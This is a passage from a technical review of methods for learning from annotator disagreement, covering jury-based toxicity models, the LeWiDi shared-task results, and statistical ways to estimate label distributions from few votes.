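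The user first specifies the traits of the jurors, such as six women and six men. The system then draws 100 juries of real annotators who fit that description, predicts each juror's rating of the comment and averages the ratings within each jury. The final score is the median of the 100 averages, so a few badly predicted jurors have little influence. A comment that scores 1 or more counts as toxic.

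The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision. Suppose members of one group would rate a comment 0.7 on average and members of another 1.5. With eight seats for the first group and four for the second, the jury's average is 0.97, so the comment stays up. Moving one seat to the second group raises the average to 1.03, and the comment counts as toxic.

Gordon and colleagues tested whether their jury model could predict how individual annotators from the training data would rate new comments. Its predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier trained on combined labels. Errors also became more even across groups, falling from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators. By contrast, the gap between men and women in the irony data didn't shrink when a model gave both groups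 the same prediction.

Some of the improvement probably comes from learning how strict each person is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on the same data in which adding one offset per annotator made predictions of individual ratings far more accurate. They did not include such a model in their comparison, so the benefit of learning more specific views is unknown.

On 550 comments with ten annotators each, the jury model predicted the group's average rating with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. The jury model had an advantage because its input identified the ten people who would answer.

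Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from platforms such as Reddit and Discord to design juries for a hypothetical social network. In the 16 juries they could analyze, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times the non-white share in the dataset. On average, the juries' decisions differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Annotators had disagreed more about these comments than about the rest.

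The 13.6% reflects both the moderators' choices and the differences between the jury model and the standard classifier. The two models would disagree on some comments even if the jury had the same makeup as the dataset. Comparing two juries within the same model would separate these effects. The study also does not show that the changed decisions were better, since that depends on whose opinion should count.

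### Do demographic traits predict individual answers?

Traits are easier to collect than hundreds of labels from each person, but in the jury experiment, most of the improvement over the standard classifier required identity. The standard classifier had an error of 0.90. A version given the annotators' traits but not their identities had an error of 0.81, and with identities the error fell to 0.61.

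That experiment leaves open whether traits are useful once a model represents each annotator individually. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this for toxic content by adding layers for demographic groups to models that already represented individuals. The group layers did not significantly improve the predictions. In principle, a model with enough labels from a person doesn't need that person's traits, because the labels already reflect anything the traits would predict.

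*Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports much the same for large language models. Training them with annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of individual answers, but training with each person's own annotations improved them by a relatively large margin. The researchers note that other traits might matter more than these four.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men would call a post hateful, and the annotators include equal numbers of both. If we don't know an annotator's gender, our best guess is "hateful", which is right 55% of the time. Knowing the gender doesn't help, because "hateful" is still the best guess for women, at 60%, and no guess does better than 50% for men, which again averages 55%.

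The women's average is only ten points higher, but moving enough jury seats from men to women could still reverse a close decision. Traits can therefore matter for deciding whose opinions a system should reflect, even when they barely help predict what any one person thinks.

The evidence that annotators' traits predict their labels varies with the task. Xu and Jurgens review studies in which gender, race or politics correlates with judgments of toxicity and hate speech, and others in which demographics do not explain differences between annotators on less socially charged tasks such as language inference. They also suggest that models trained with demographic data may rely more on signals from particular annotators than on patterns across a group. This could happen when only one or two people in the dataset have a particular combination of traits.

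### Few labels, new people and privacy

The designs differ greatly in how much they must learn about each annotator. The table assumes two labels, a shared network that outputs 768 numbers, as BERT does, and embeddings of 32 numbers, as in the jury model.

| Design | Parameters per annotator | Parameters for 17,280 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd layer | 4 | 69,000 |
| Annotator-specific head | 1,538 | 26.6 million |
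| Annotator embedding | 32 | 553,000 |

The toxicity dataset has only about 31 ratings per annotator, far too few to fit 1,538 parameters reliably. Guan and colleagues dealt with this problem by giving one combined head to all the doctors with fewer than 1,000 images. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest grouping annotators who tend to agree and training one head per group, an approach that *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) takes up for subjective language tasks. Grouping reduces the number of parameters, but someone with unusual views may still be outvoted within the group.

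A person who was absent from the training data has no matrix, head or embedding. Predictions for that person can use the average across known annotators, rely on the person's traits, or draw on some items the person labels first. Some shared-task systems take the last approach and give a language model examples of the person's earlier answers. When the annotators were few or unrepresentative, their average may not match how the wider public would divide. The average of 18 heads, for example, estimates how those 18 people would divide.

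The same limit applies to juries, since every juror must come from the dataset. The toxicity test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men. The jury system does not fill seats from a group with too few members, so Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the moderators' specifications.

Learned weights can also defeat the purpose of modelling people separately. Giving some doctors more weight improved the diagnoses because the test images had an agreed grade. For hate speech, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn that weighting heads to predict the majority label more accurately could exclude annotators who often disagree with the majority, giving them even less influence than in an ordinary vote.

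A model of each annotator also records that person's views and can predict how they would judge posts about race or religion that they never agreed to rate. Removing names may not be enough to protect annotators, because a colleague might recognize someone in a small pool from a few traits. Gordon and colleagues point out that an attacker could link the data to other records, and that useful juror traits, such as sexual orientation, are often among the most private. They recommend telling annotators about this risk before collecting labels. They also recommend investigating differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what anyone can learn about one person.

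## What have the shared tasks on learning with disagreements found?

A shared task is a research competition in which teams work on the same problem with the same data. The organizers publish labelled items for training, keep the test labels secret, and score every team's predictions in the same way. The LeWiDi competitions on learning with disagreements used this format in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The LeWiDi website lists no later edition, but it still lists the 2025 one as upcoming, so it may be out of date.

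### From one submission to thirty

*SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes the first edition, which had two image datasets, CIFAR-10H and LabelMe, and three language datasets, including one for predicting which of two short texts people would find funnier. More than 100 groups signed up, but only one submitted predictions for the final test. The organizers had supplied strong models to build on, and two groups explained that they couldn't come up with a new method. The team that submitted worked mostly on CIFAR-10H and did well there by training a stronger network on majority labels, so its success had little to do with learning from disagreement.

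For 2023, the organizers chose four subjective language tasks: detecting hate speech about Brexit, misogyny in Arabic tweets, abuse of chatbots, and offensive tweets. They set only a simple baseline, and 30 teams submitted predictions. The Brexit data shows how a soft label can lose information. Three of its six annotators were Muslim immigrants in the UK, and the other three were a control group. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants called the tweet hateful and the control group did not. The soft label for such a tweet is an even split, which doesn't record which group called it hateful.

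No training method clearly won in 2023. According to *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, the top two teams trained on soft labels, but so did some of the worst. Two teams used annotator-specific heads, and their cross-entropies on the Brexit tweets were 0.756 and 2.992, compared with 2.715 for always predicting the most common label (lower is better). Systems that used information about the annotators generally did better, but none of the seven best teams published a paper, so it is hard to say why they did well.

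The 2023 results also show that a majority label means little on a contested item. When between 40% and 60% of annotators chose each label, the 14 best systems got the majority label wrong 46% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

### Four datasets and two tasks in 2025

The third edition asked teams to predict each item's soft label, each annotator's own answer, or both.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Items | Annotators | Training answers per annotator |
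|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPICo | Whether a reply on social media is ironic | 18,778 | 506 | 120 |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 29 |
| Paraphrase | How close two questions are in meaning, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 400 |
| VariErr NLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 500 | 4 | 361 |

The irony data covers nine languages. In the two small datasets, annotators also explained their answers, and in VariErr NLI they could choose more than one label.

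Leonardelli and colleagues report that 15 teams took part, although their leaderboard lists 13 teams and two baselines. They ranked the systems on each dataset, treated statistically indistinguishable scores as ties, and averaged the ranks. The next table gives the scores for predicting individual answers, where lower is better. For irony and inference, the score is the share of answers predicted incorrectly. For sarcasm and paraphrase, it is the average error divided by the range of the scale, so a score of 0.1 is an average error of half a step on the sarcasm scale and one step on the paraphrase scale.

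| System | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL (1st) | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa (2nd) | 0.300 | 0.172 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter (3rd) | 0.319 | 0.228 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Most frequent label (5th) | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

A baseline that always gave the most frequent label came fifth, ahead of five of the nine teams. Three of those five had skipped at least one dataset and received the random baseline's score for it, which makes the teams look somewhat worse than they were. But on irony, only Opt-ICL significantly beat the most-frequent-label baseline, even among the teams that submitted predictions, and it removed fewer than one in ten of the baseline's errors. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made irony hard, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the sarcasm data has even more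 and Opt-ICL cut the baseline's error there by about a third.

Most teams beat the equivalent soft-label baseline, which predicts the same distribution for every item. The scores below are Manhattan distances for irony and inference, and Wasserstein distances for the other two.

| System | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL (1st) | 0.422 | 0.746 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
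| DeMeVa (2nd) | 0.469 | 0.792 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter (3rd) | 0.447 | 0.835 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Same distribution for every item (8th) | 0.518 | 1.170 | 3.231 | 0.595 |

All three leading systems predicted each annotator's answer and then combined the answers into a soft label. Leonardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding individual annotators improves predictions of the whole group. However, two teams that didn't model individuals each tied for first place on one dataset. PromotionGo scored 0.428 on irony with an ensemble of multilingual models trained partly on machine-translated copies of the data. Uncertain Mis(Takes) scored 0.308 on inference by having a language model write 128 explanations per item and measuring how much their meanings differed. The team reasoned that if an item is ambiguous, explanations for different labels won't entail one another.

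### How Opt-ICL used past answers

The winning system relies on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, describe three steps, starting from a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters:

1. They trained the model on more than 40 other datasets in which answers vary or are uncertain. This method, called Spectrum Tuning, comes from a separate 2025 paper by Sorensen, Newman and colleagues and is meant to improve both calibration and learning from examples.
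2. They trained it further on each competition dataset. Every training sequence contained the answers of one annotator, so the model practiced inferring a person's habits from that person's earlier answers.
3. To predict a new answer, they filled the prompt with the annotator's demographic details and as many of the person's past answers as would fit, then read off the model's probability for each possible label.

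The individual task required a single answer. For the two rating scales, Sorensen and Choi submitted the median of the predicted distribution, because it minimizes the expected distance. Suppose the model assigns sarcasm ratings of 1, 2 and 6 probabilities of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45. The most likely rating is 6, but answering 6 would be off by 2.6 steps on average, while answering 2, the median, would be off by 2.2.

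For the soft labels, they averaged the predicted distributions of the people who had labelled the item. On sarcasm and inference, they also mixed in the single answers because this scored better on the development data. The mixture makes the predictions more certain, and both distances reward some exaggeration when an item has few votes, so the better score doesn't necessarily mean a better estimate of how a wider population would answer.

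Sorensen and Choi then removed one component at a time. The table gives the scores for individual answers.

| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| One past answer in the prompt | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No demographic details | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| No Spectrum Tuning | 0.303 | 0.157 | 0.120 | 0.247 |
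| No training on the competition data | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| Neither kind of training | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
| Neither kind, 27 billion parameters | 0.312 | 0.176 | 0.120 | 0.246 |

Annotators' past answers mattered on all four datasets. Cutting them to one made the predictions significantly worse in seven of eight comparisons across the two tasks. Demographic details made a significant difference only on the irony dataset, where the effect was small. On the paraphrase dataset, the prompt also contained the annotator's ID, so the model could in principle have relied on what it had learned about that person in training, but its error still nearly doubled when the past answers were missing.

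Training on the competition data helped on the two large datasets, irony and sarcasm, but not on the two small ones, paraphrase and inference. On the large datasets, the trained model did better than a model more than twice its size that lacked this training. Spectrum Tuning significantly improved only the irony predictions, although its training data contained no irony detection. The paraphrase and inference test sets had only 50 items each, so moderate effects of either kind of training could have gone undetected there.

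### DeMeVa: prompting without training

DeMeVa, the runner-up, showed that a general-purpose language model can predict individual annotators' answers nearly as well without further training. Ignatev and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten of an annotator's past answers and asked it to predict that person's answer to a new item. They then counted the predicted answers to make a soft label.

DeMeVa's soft labels were probably less accurate because it counts single answers, which discards the model's confidence in each one. Opt-ICL averages probabilities instead. On irony, the two systems were almost equally good at predicting individuals, with error rates of 30.0% for DeMeVa and 28.9% for Opt-ICL, but Opt-ICL's soft labels were clearly closer to the annotators' (a distance of 0.422, compared with 0.469 for DeMeVa).

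Ignatev and colleagues compared choosing the ten examples by similarity to the new item with choosing them to match the proportions in which the annotator used each label. Similarity worked slightly better for irony, but matching the proportions worked better for soft labels on sarcasm, lowering the distance from 0.84 to 0.79, perhaps because it shows the model how the person uses a six-point scale.

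Ignatev and colleagues also tested adding the annotators' explanations to the examples and concluded that these improve predictions. With GPT-4o, the soft-label distance on inference fell from 0.44 to 0.38. But with Llama 3.1 70B and the same selection method, it rose from 0.36 to 0.44, so the benefit seems to depend on the model. The choice of model mattered even more on irony, where Llama and Claude Haiku 3.5 did worse than always giving the most frequent label. They attribute this to weak support for some of the nine languages.

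The prompts conveyed annotators' habits well. One annotator in the paraphrase task often rated unrelated questions 0 where others gave negative ratings, and the models imitated this without predicting 0 for the two annotators who rarely used it. The models were worse at recognizing which items would divide people, and often predicted unanimity for items that looked simple. In one irony item, a post recalls when a silver rupee was a day's wage, and the reply asks, "How old are you?" Most annotators found the reply ironic, though the post gives no obvious reason for irony.

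### Where a smaller model won

The third-placed system, twinhter, is based on BERT, a far smaller and older model than GPT-4o or Gemma 3. It treats each pair of text and annotator as a separate training example and adds background information about the annotator where available. It performed best on paraphrase and inference, and its lead in predicting individual answers was statistically significant on both.

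A likely reason is the number of answers each annotator gave. The paraphrase data has 400 training answers per annotator, and twinhter could learn from all of them, while Opt-ICL's prompt had room for only about 35. The sarcasm data has about 29 per annotator, nearly all of which fit in the prompt, and Opt-ICL won easily there. Fine-tuning may therefore suit datasets with a few annotators who each gave many answers, while prompting may suit those with many annotators who each gave few.

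The annotators' explanations may also have contributed. All three leading systems used them, but Leonardelli and colleagues don't specify whether twinhter's input included the explanations for the test items. If it did, the task would have been much easier, since an explanation such as "the companies are different" reveals most of the answer.

Demographic details seem to have helped the smaller models more than the large ones. The McMaster team, which came fourth, found that nationality and ethnicity improved its RoBERTa model. The twinhter team found that annotator details helped most on the datasets with few annotators. But with only four annotators, age, gender and nationality together may simply identify the person, so the twinhter result is weak evidence that people with the same traits answer alike.

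### Why best-of-N sampling failed

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often do better on mathematics with best-of-N sampling, in which they make several attempts and a judge picks the best one. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, tested this method on the competition data with Qwen3-32B. The model predicted each soft label ten times, and a second language model graded every step of the reasoning behind each prediction as great, okay or bad. The system then chose the prediction with the highest proportion of great steps.

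Ruiz and colleagues did not train the model, so they could test it on the training items. The table gives soft-label distances, and those for irony and inference appear to be on half the leaderboard's scale.

| Method | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution for every item | 0.26 | 1.14 | 2.89 | 0.27 |
| One prediction | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.22 |
| Best of ten, chosen by the judge | 0.26 | 1.01 | 1.93 | 0.22 |
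| Average of ten | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.78 | 0.20 |
| Best of ten, chosen using the human answers | 0.11 | 0.51 | 1.29 | 0.11 |

The judge's choice was no better than a single prediction. To rule out a programming error, Ruiz and colleagues ran the same method on two sets of mathematics problems, where it raised accuracy by 14% and 18%.

Ruiz and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because developers train reasoning models mainly on mathematics, code and logic. Qwen3's reasoning steps were vaguer on the annotation tasks, which made good steps harder to tell from bad ones, and it wrote about ten times as much on problems from a difficult mathematics competition. They did not test these explanations. They see no conflict in principle between disagreement and grading steps, because a soft label is also either close to the human answers or not. But a judge can check a step in algebra by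 logic alone, whereas checking a step such as "about a third of readers will find this sarcastic" requires knowing what people think, because the step can be reasonable and still wrong.

Averaging helps for a simple mathematical reason. If q_1 to q_N are the predictions and p is the human soft label, the triangle inequality gives

d((1/N) Σ q_n, p) ≤ (1/N) Σ d(q_n, p)

for both Manhattan and Wasserstein distance. The average prediction can therefore never be further from the human answers than the individual predictions are on average. The gain is largest when the predictions err in different directions, and Ruiz and colleagues did find that averaging helped most on items where the ten predictions varied most.

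The last row of the table suggests that a perfect judge could roughly halve the error on three of the datasets. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because with ten varied predictions and only about five human answers, one prediction will often come close by luck.

### Can language models predict disagreement?

Prompted language models can predict some disagreement, but their success depends heavily on having the annotators' past answers. Ruiz and colleagues' system, which apparently didn't use past answers, mispredicted 41.4% of individual irony judgments on the test set, while always predicting the most frequent label would have mispredicted 31.6%. Even with past answers in the prompt, Gemma 3 needed further training to clearly beat that baseline.

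The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Ruiz and colleagues found that telling Qwen3 to consider diverse interpretations improved its predictions by a small but statistically significant amount. Ignatev and colleagues cite Ni and colleagues (2025), who found that step-by-step reasoning helped models trained on human feedback match human perspectives. The competition's results don't show whether reasoning helps, because the reasoning and non-reasoning systems differed in too many other ways. The competition's models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

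### Every annotator was already known

Leonardelli and colleagues warn that every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore did not test whether a system can predict the answers of new people, as most real applications would require. This overlap also affects the soft-label results because Opt-ICL and DeMeVa, like the jury model, were given the identities of the people who had labelled each test item. That advantage may not carry over to estimating how a whole population would divide.

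Opt-ICL could accept a new annotator without retraining if that person first answered some items. Its one-example version roughly indicates how well it might predict the answers of a person who has answered only one item, since the irony and sarcasm prompts did not contain annotator IDs. With one past answer, its sarcasm error was 0.185, compared with 0.156 for the full system and 0.239 for the most-frequent-label baseline. On irony, its error rate was 30.5%, only about one percentage point better than the baseline. These figures may be optimistic for new people, because the model had already trained on other answers from the annotators it was tested on.

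## How can a label distribution be estimated from few annotators?

Many of the datasets in the language experiments have between three and six votes per item. A panel that small often gives a poor estimate of how the population of annotators would vote. For example, a post that 60% of the population would call hateful can easily get a "not hateful" majority. Collecting more votes reduces the error but is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the distribution more accurately from the votes they have.

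### How large is the sampling error?

Suppose a share p_k of the population would choose label k, and n randomly drawn people vote independently. The observed share of that label, s_k, then has a variance of p_k(1 − p_k)/n. Adding up the variances of all the labels gives the expected squared error:

E Σ (s_k − p_k)² = (1 − Σ p_k²) / n

For the 60-40 post, the numerator is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the observed "hateful" share.

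| Votes | Expected squared error | Typical error in the "hateful" share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 49 points |
| 5 | 0.096 | 22 points |
| 10 | 0.048 | 15 points |
| 50 | 0.0096 | 7 points |
| 100 | 0.0048 | 5 points |

Halving the typical error takes four times as many votes. Clear items need fewer, since a 90-10 post has a numerator of only 0.18.

The same error affects the test set. If a model predicts q_k without knowing who voted, its expected Brier score against n votes is

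Σ (q_k − p_k)² + (1 − Σ p_k²) / n

A perfect model makes the first term zero but still scores 0.096 on average on 60-40 posts with five votes. No model can average lower on these posts without information about which people voted. A system with that information, such as the jury model, can score lower by predicting those people's votes instead of the population's.

The floor is the same for every model, so on average it doesn't change their ranking, but it makes improvements look smaller. If two models score 0.116 and 0.106 on these posts, the second looks only 9% better, but its squared distance from the true distribution is half as large (0.010 instead of 0.020). Bisharat and colleagues therefore measured progress in their cyberbullying study towards an estimated floor of 0.069 rather than zero.

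A dataset's own votes can be used to estimate the floor. Small panels understate disagreement, so the observed value of 1 − Σ s_k² has to be divided by n − 1 instead of n. For a 3-2 vote this gives 0.48/4 = 0.12. The estimate for one item is rough, but the average over many items is accurate. Each item needs at least two votes, because a single vote gives no information about disagreement.

### Adding prior votes

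Shrinkage moves the observed shares towards a prior guess by adding imaginary votes to the real ones. With a_k prior votes for label k and A prior votes in total, the estimate is

(n_k + a_k) / (n + A)

If we add two prior votes, one "hateful" and one "not hateful", a 5-0 vote gives an estimate of 6/7, or about 86%, and a 3-2 vote gives 4/7, or about 57%.

Shrinkage introduces a bias but reduces the effect of chance. For the 60-40 post, these two prior votes lower the expected squared error from 0.096 to 0.051. For a post that everyone would call hateful, they raise it from 0 to 0.041. With five real votes, an even prior reduces the expected error unless the true split is more lopsided than about 87-13. The dataset's overall label shares are often a more sensible prior than an even split, and testing on held-out votes can show how many prior votes work best.

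When five annotators all choose the same one of two labels, adding one prior vote for each label gives that label a target of 6/7, or 86%, the same as label smoothing with α = 2/7. But the effect of shrinkage depends on the number of votes. If 50 annotators agree, shrinkage gives a target of 51/52, or 98%, while label smoothing with the same α still gives 86%.

### Borrowing votes from similar items

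Pooling combines the votes on items that probably have similar label distributions. Liu, Venkatachalam and colleagues proposed it in *Learning to Predict Population-Level Label Distributions* (2019) for datasets with only five to ten labels per item. As Ignatev and colleagues explain, the method assumes that people's readings of an item usually follow one of a limited number of distributions, and that items with similar meanings tend to share a distribution. An algorithm groups the items into clusters. All the votes in a cluster then form a single soft label, which a classifier learns to predict for each item in the cluster.

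Suppose a cluster contains 20 posts with five votes each, and on average 60% of people would call a post in it hateful. If all 20 posts have the same label distribution, pooling their 100 votes cuts the expected squared error of each post's estimated distribution from 0.096 to 0.0048. Real posts will have different distributions, and pooling erases those differences.

| Spread of the true shares (standard deviation) | Error with separate votes | Error with pooled votes |
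|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.096 | 0.005 |
| 10 points | 0.092 | 0.024 |
| 20 points | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 25 points | 0.071 | 0.122 |

Pooling can therefore work with fairly loose clusters when each item has only five votes, but it would need much tighter clusters with 50 votes per item.

These figures assume that the clusters don't depend on chance variation in the votes. Liu and colleagues pooled items with similar ratings, which makes this harder to guarantee. In the extreme case, an algorithm that put all the 5-0 posts in one cluster would return a pooled vote of 100% without correcting any sampling error. Clustering by the text avoids this problem, but two posts on the same subject may have very different label distributions.

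Later work varies how votes are shared between items. *Neighborhood-based Pooling for Population-level Label Distribution Learning* (2020) uses neighborhoods of similar items instead of clusters. *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data* (2023) also pools related items before training, and represents each item by its label shares, without annotator identities, because most datasets have so few labels. Ignatev and colleagues kept each item's own soft label as the target. They sorted the items into at most five clusters and used the clusters only to push predictions into a certain range. This should do less damage when a cluster mixes unlike items.

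DisCo, a 2023 model by Weerasooriya and colleagues, pools information across annotators as well as items. Xu and Jurgens describe it as modelling disagreement at the level of individual responses, items and the population. It predicts how a population would divide by aggregating over annotators, so it doesn't need every annotator to label every item.

DisCo still needs enough labels from each annotator. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) tested it independently and found that it could predict different labels for the same text, especially where annotators disagreed. But on one dataset with three labels, it confidently learned only one label for more than 75% of the samples and several labels for about 12%. The study attributes this to the small number of annotations per person. DisCo may suit a project with a few annotators who each label many items better than one with thousands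 who each label a handful.

### Inferring distributions from single labels

A widely used algorithm for label enhancement, the recovery of distributions from ordinary labels, is graph Laplacian label enhancement (GLLE), which *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) uses as a comparison method. It has three main steps:

1. Turn each item x_i into a list of features φ(x_i) with a fixed formula, and set its estimated distribution to d_i = W φ(x_i). The matrix W is the same for all items.
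2. Measure how similar two items are with a_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ²), but set a_ij to zero unless the items are near neighbors.
3. Find the W that minimizes Σ_i ‖d_i − y_i‖² + λ Σ_ij a_ij ‖d_i − d_j‖², where y_i is the recorded label.

The first sum keeps each estimate close to the item's own label. The second penalizes differences between neighbors, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. If necessary, the user then rescales each estimate so that its probabilities add up to 1.

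Suppose five posts have almost identical features and one vote each, three for "hateful" and two for "not hateful". The best compromise gives all five a distribution close to (0.6, 0.4). GLLE in effect pools votes across neighbors, relying on the same assumption that similar items have similar label distributions.

The assumption fails if the features measure the wrong kind of similarity. *Label Information Bottleneck for Label Enhancement* (2023) gives the example of facial expressions. The features of a photograph also depend on who is in it, so GLLE may treat a happy and an angry picture of the same person as neighbors. The paper's method is designed to keep only the features relevant to the labels. *Generalized Label Enhancement with Sample Correlations* (2020) criticizes GLLE for using only local similarities and making too little use of the labels.

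*Label Distribution Learning from Logical Label* (2023) criticizes the first sum in the loss. If "plant" and "sky" both apply to a landscape, both have a recorded value of 1, so the sum pushes their estimated values towards equality even when the picture is mostly sky.

If each single label is one random person's vote, the labels of many similar items can be used to estimate the share of people who would choose each answer. Majority labels show only how often each answer wins, so smoothing them between neighbors cannot recover the vote shares.

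### Asking each annotator for more

A vote doesn't show how sure the annotator was. Collins, Bhatt and Weller, in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, tested whether a few people who give probabilities can replace many who give votes. They recruited 248 people in the United States to label 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of them chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed. Each participant saw 27 images, including two repeats. For each image, the participant named:

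- the most probable label, with a probability from 0 to 100;
- a second label with its own probability, if there was one;
- any labels that the image definitely did not show.

The instructions also asked participants to consider how 100 crowdworkers might respond. If someone gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers divided the other 10% equally among the labels the person had not ruled out. They then averaged the distributions from the roughly six people who saw each image.

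To compare these soft labels with the 51 votes per image in CIFAR-10H, Collins and colleagues trained three types of network on about 7,000 images. They changed the targets for only 900 of these images and kept the original labels for the rest. The table gives average results on 3,000 held-out CIFAR-10H images. Lower values are better.

| Target for the 900 images | Cross-entropy with human labels | Calibration error |
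|---|---|---|
| Original hard label | 2.026 | 0.277 |
| Same probability for all ten labels | 1.599 | 0.203 |
| 51 votes | 1.325 | 0.201 |
| Probabilities from about six people | 1.369 | 0.203 |

Training on six people's probabilities worked about as well as training on 51 people's votes. But a uniform target, which contains no information about the image, gave about 60% of the improvement in cross-entropy and nearly all of the improvement in calibration. Much of the benefit therefore came from making the networks less confident, as in the experiments on label smoothing.

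When the researchers drew one person's answer at random for each training batch instead of averaging, the cross-entropy was 1.281 with elicited probabilities and 1.293 with votes, a difference well within the margin of error. The elicited labels had a clearer advantage when each image had only one or two annotators.

Elicitation takes longer than voting. A participant took a median of 32 seconds per image, compared with about 1.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10H vote, so six elicited answers took 192 seconds and 51 votes took about 92. A simpler form of elicitation might be enough. When Collins and colleagues used only the names of each person's two most probable labels, weighted equally, the cross-entropy was 1.300 and the estimated time was 77 seconds per image. Elicitation makes most sense when annotators are scarce, for example when only a few specialists can read a scan.

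Elicited probabilities also measure something slightly different from vote shares. If everyone is 51% sure a picture shows a cat and 49% sure it shows a dog, they will all vote "cat". The label distribution is then (1, 0), while the average of their probabilities is (0.51, 0.49). The average may describe the image better, but it doesn't predict how people would vote. The question about 100 crowdworkers may bring elicited probabilities and vote shares closer together.

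People are also poor at putting numbers on their own uncertainty, so the digit annotators in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" instead of giving probabilities. The researchers also decided against having annotators tick every label that applies on a list, because people tend to tick the first plausible option and give the others little thought. The exact value given to "unsure" doesn't seem to matter much. Counting it as a full "yes" or as half of one changed accuracy against the original labels by less than two percentage points.

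### Estimating a distribution from explanations

Annotators can also explain their answers, and a language model can use a few of these explanations to estimate the label distribution of a larger group. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024) tested this on natural language inference and found that adding a few explanations to the prompt brought the model's estimates closer to the ChaosNLI distributions.

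Human explanations are expensive to collect, so *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) used language models to write explanations for each possible label. When a few human labels guided the choice of explanations, these worked about as well as human-written ones. The method could therefore extend to datasets with a few votes per item and no explanations.

A small average distance from the human answers doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, sets of estimates with similar average distances had visibly different shapes, and classifiers trained on them behaved differently. For example, a model that predicts nearly the same moderate split for every item may have a small average distance even though its predictions don't show which items divide people. The study therefore added distance correlation, which measures whether the estimates and the human answers vary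 together across items.

A few human votes per item still seem necessary, because language models have done worse without human answers to guide them. The 32 models that Li and colleagues pooled were only as accurate as two to four human votes. Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Who Disagrees* that prompted models failed to recover the structure of human disagreement on subjective content, even with step-by-step reasoning.

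### One vote on many items, or many votes on a few?

Someone who can collect 1,000 votes could label 1,000 items once each or ten items 100 times each. For training, labeling 1,000 items once is usually better in theory, because errors in single votes average out over similar items.

Suppose we want to know what share of people would call a certain type of post hateful. The share averages 60% across posts of that type, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

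| Posts | Votes per post | Typical error in the estimated average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.5 points |

Collecting more votes on the same ten posts gives a more precise estimate of their label distributions, but those posts may not be typical of the rest. If each post gets only one vote, the annotators must be chosen at random. A large network could also memorize the single votes, in which case collecting more votes per post would help.

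Two earlier results are consistent with this reasoning. Bisharat and colleagues needed only one vote per comment to fit their calibration map, and Schmarje and colleagues got most of their accuracy gain from labelling every image once.

Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, reached a different conclusion. They trained RoBERTa on language inference with a fixed total number of labels. One version used a single label per item. The other used ten labels on each of 500 items and one on each of the rest, and trained on the 500 items last. With 150,000 labels, for instance, it had 145,000 items with one label and 500 with ten. The table shows results on 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI.

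| Total labels | KL divergence, single labels only | KL divergence, some items with ten votes | Accuracy, single labels only | Accuracy, some items with ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0.572 | 0.216 | 57.8% | 64.6% |
| 15,000 | 0.686 | 0.258 | 52.8% | 56.2% |
| 6,000 | 0.753 | 0.414 | 52.6% | 53.1% |

The order of training mattered. When the researchers shuffled the 500 items in with the other 145,000, the KL divergence fell only to 0.370.

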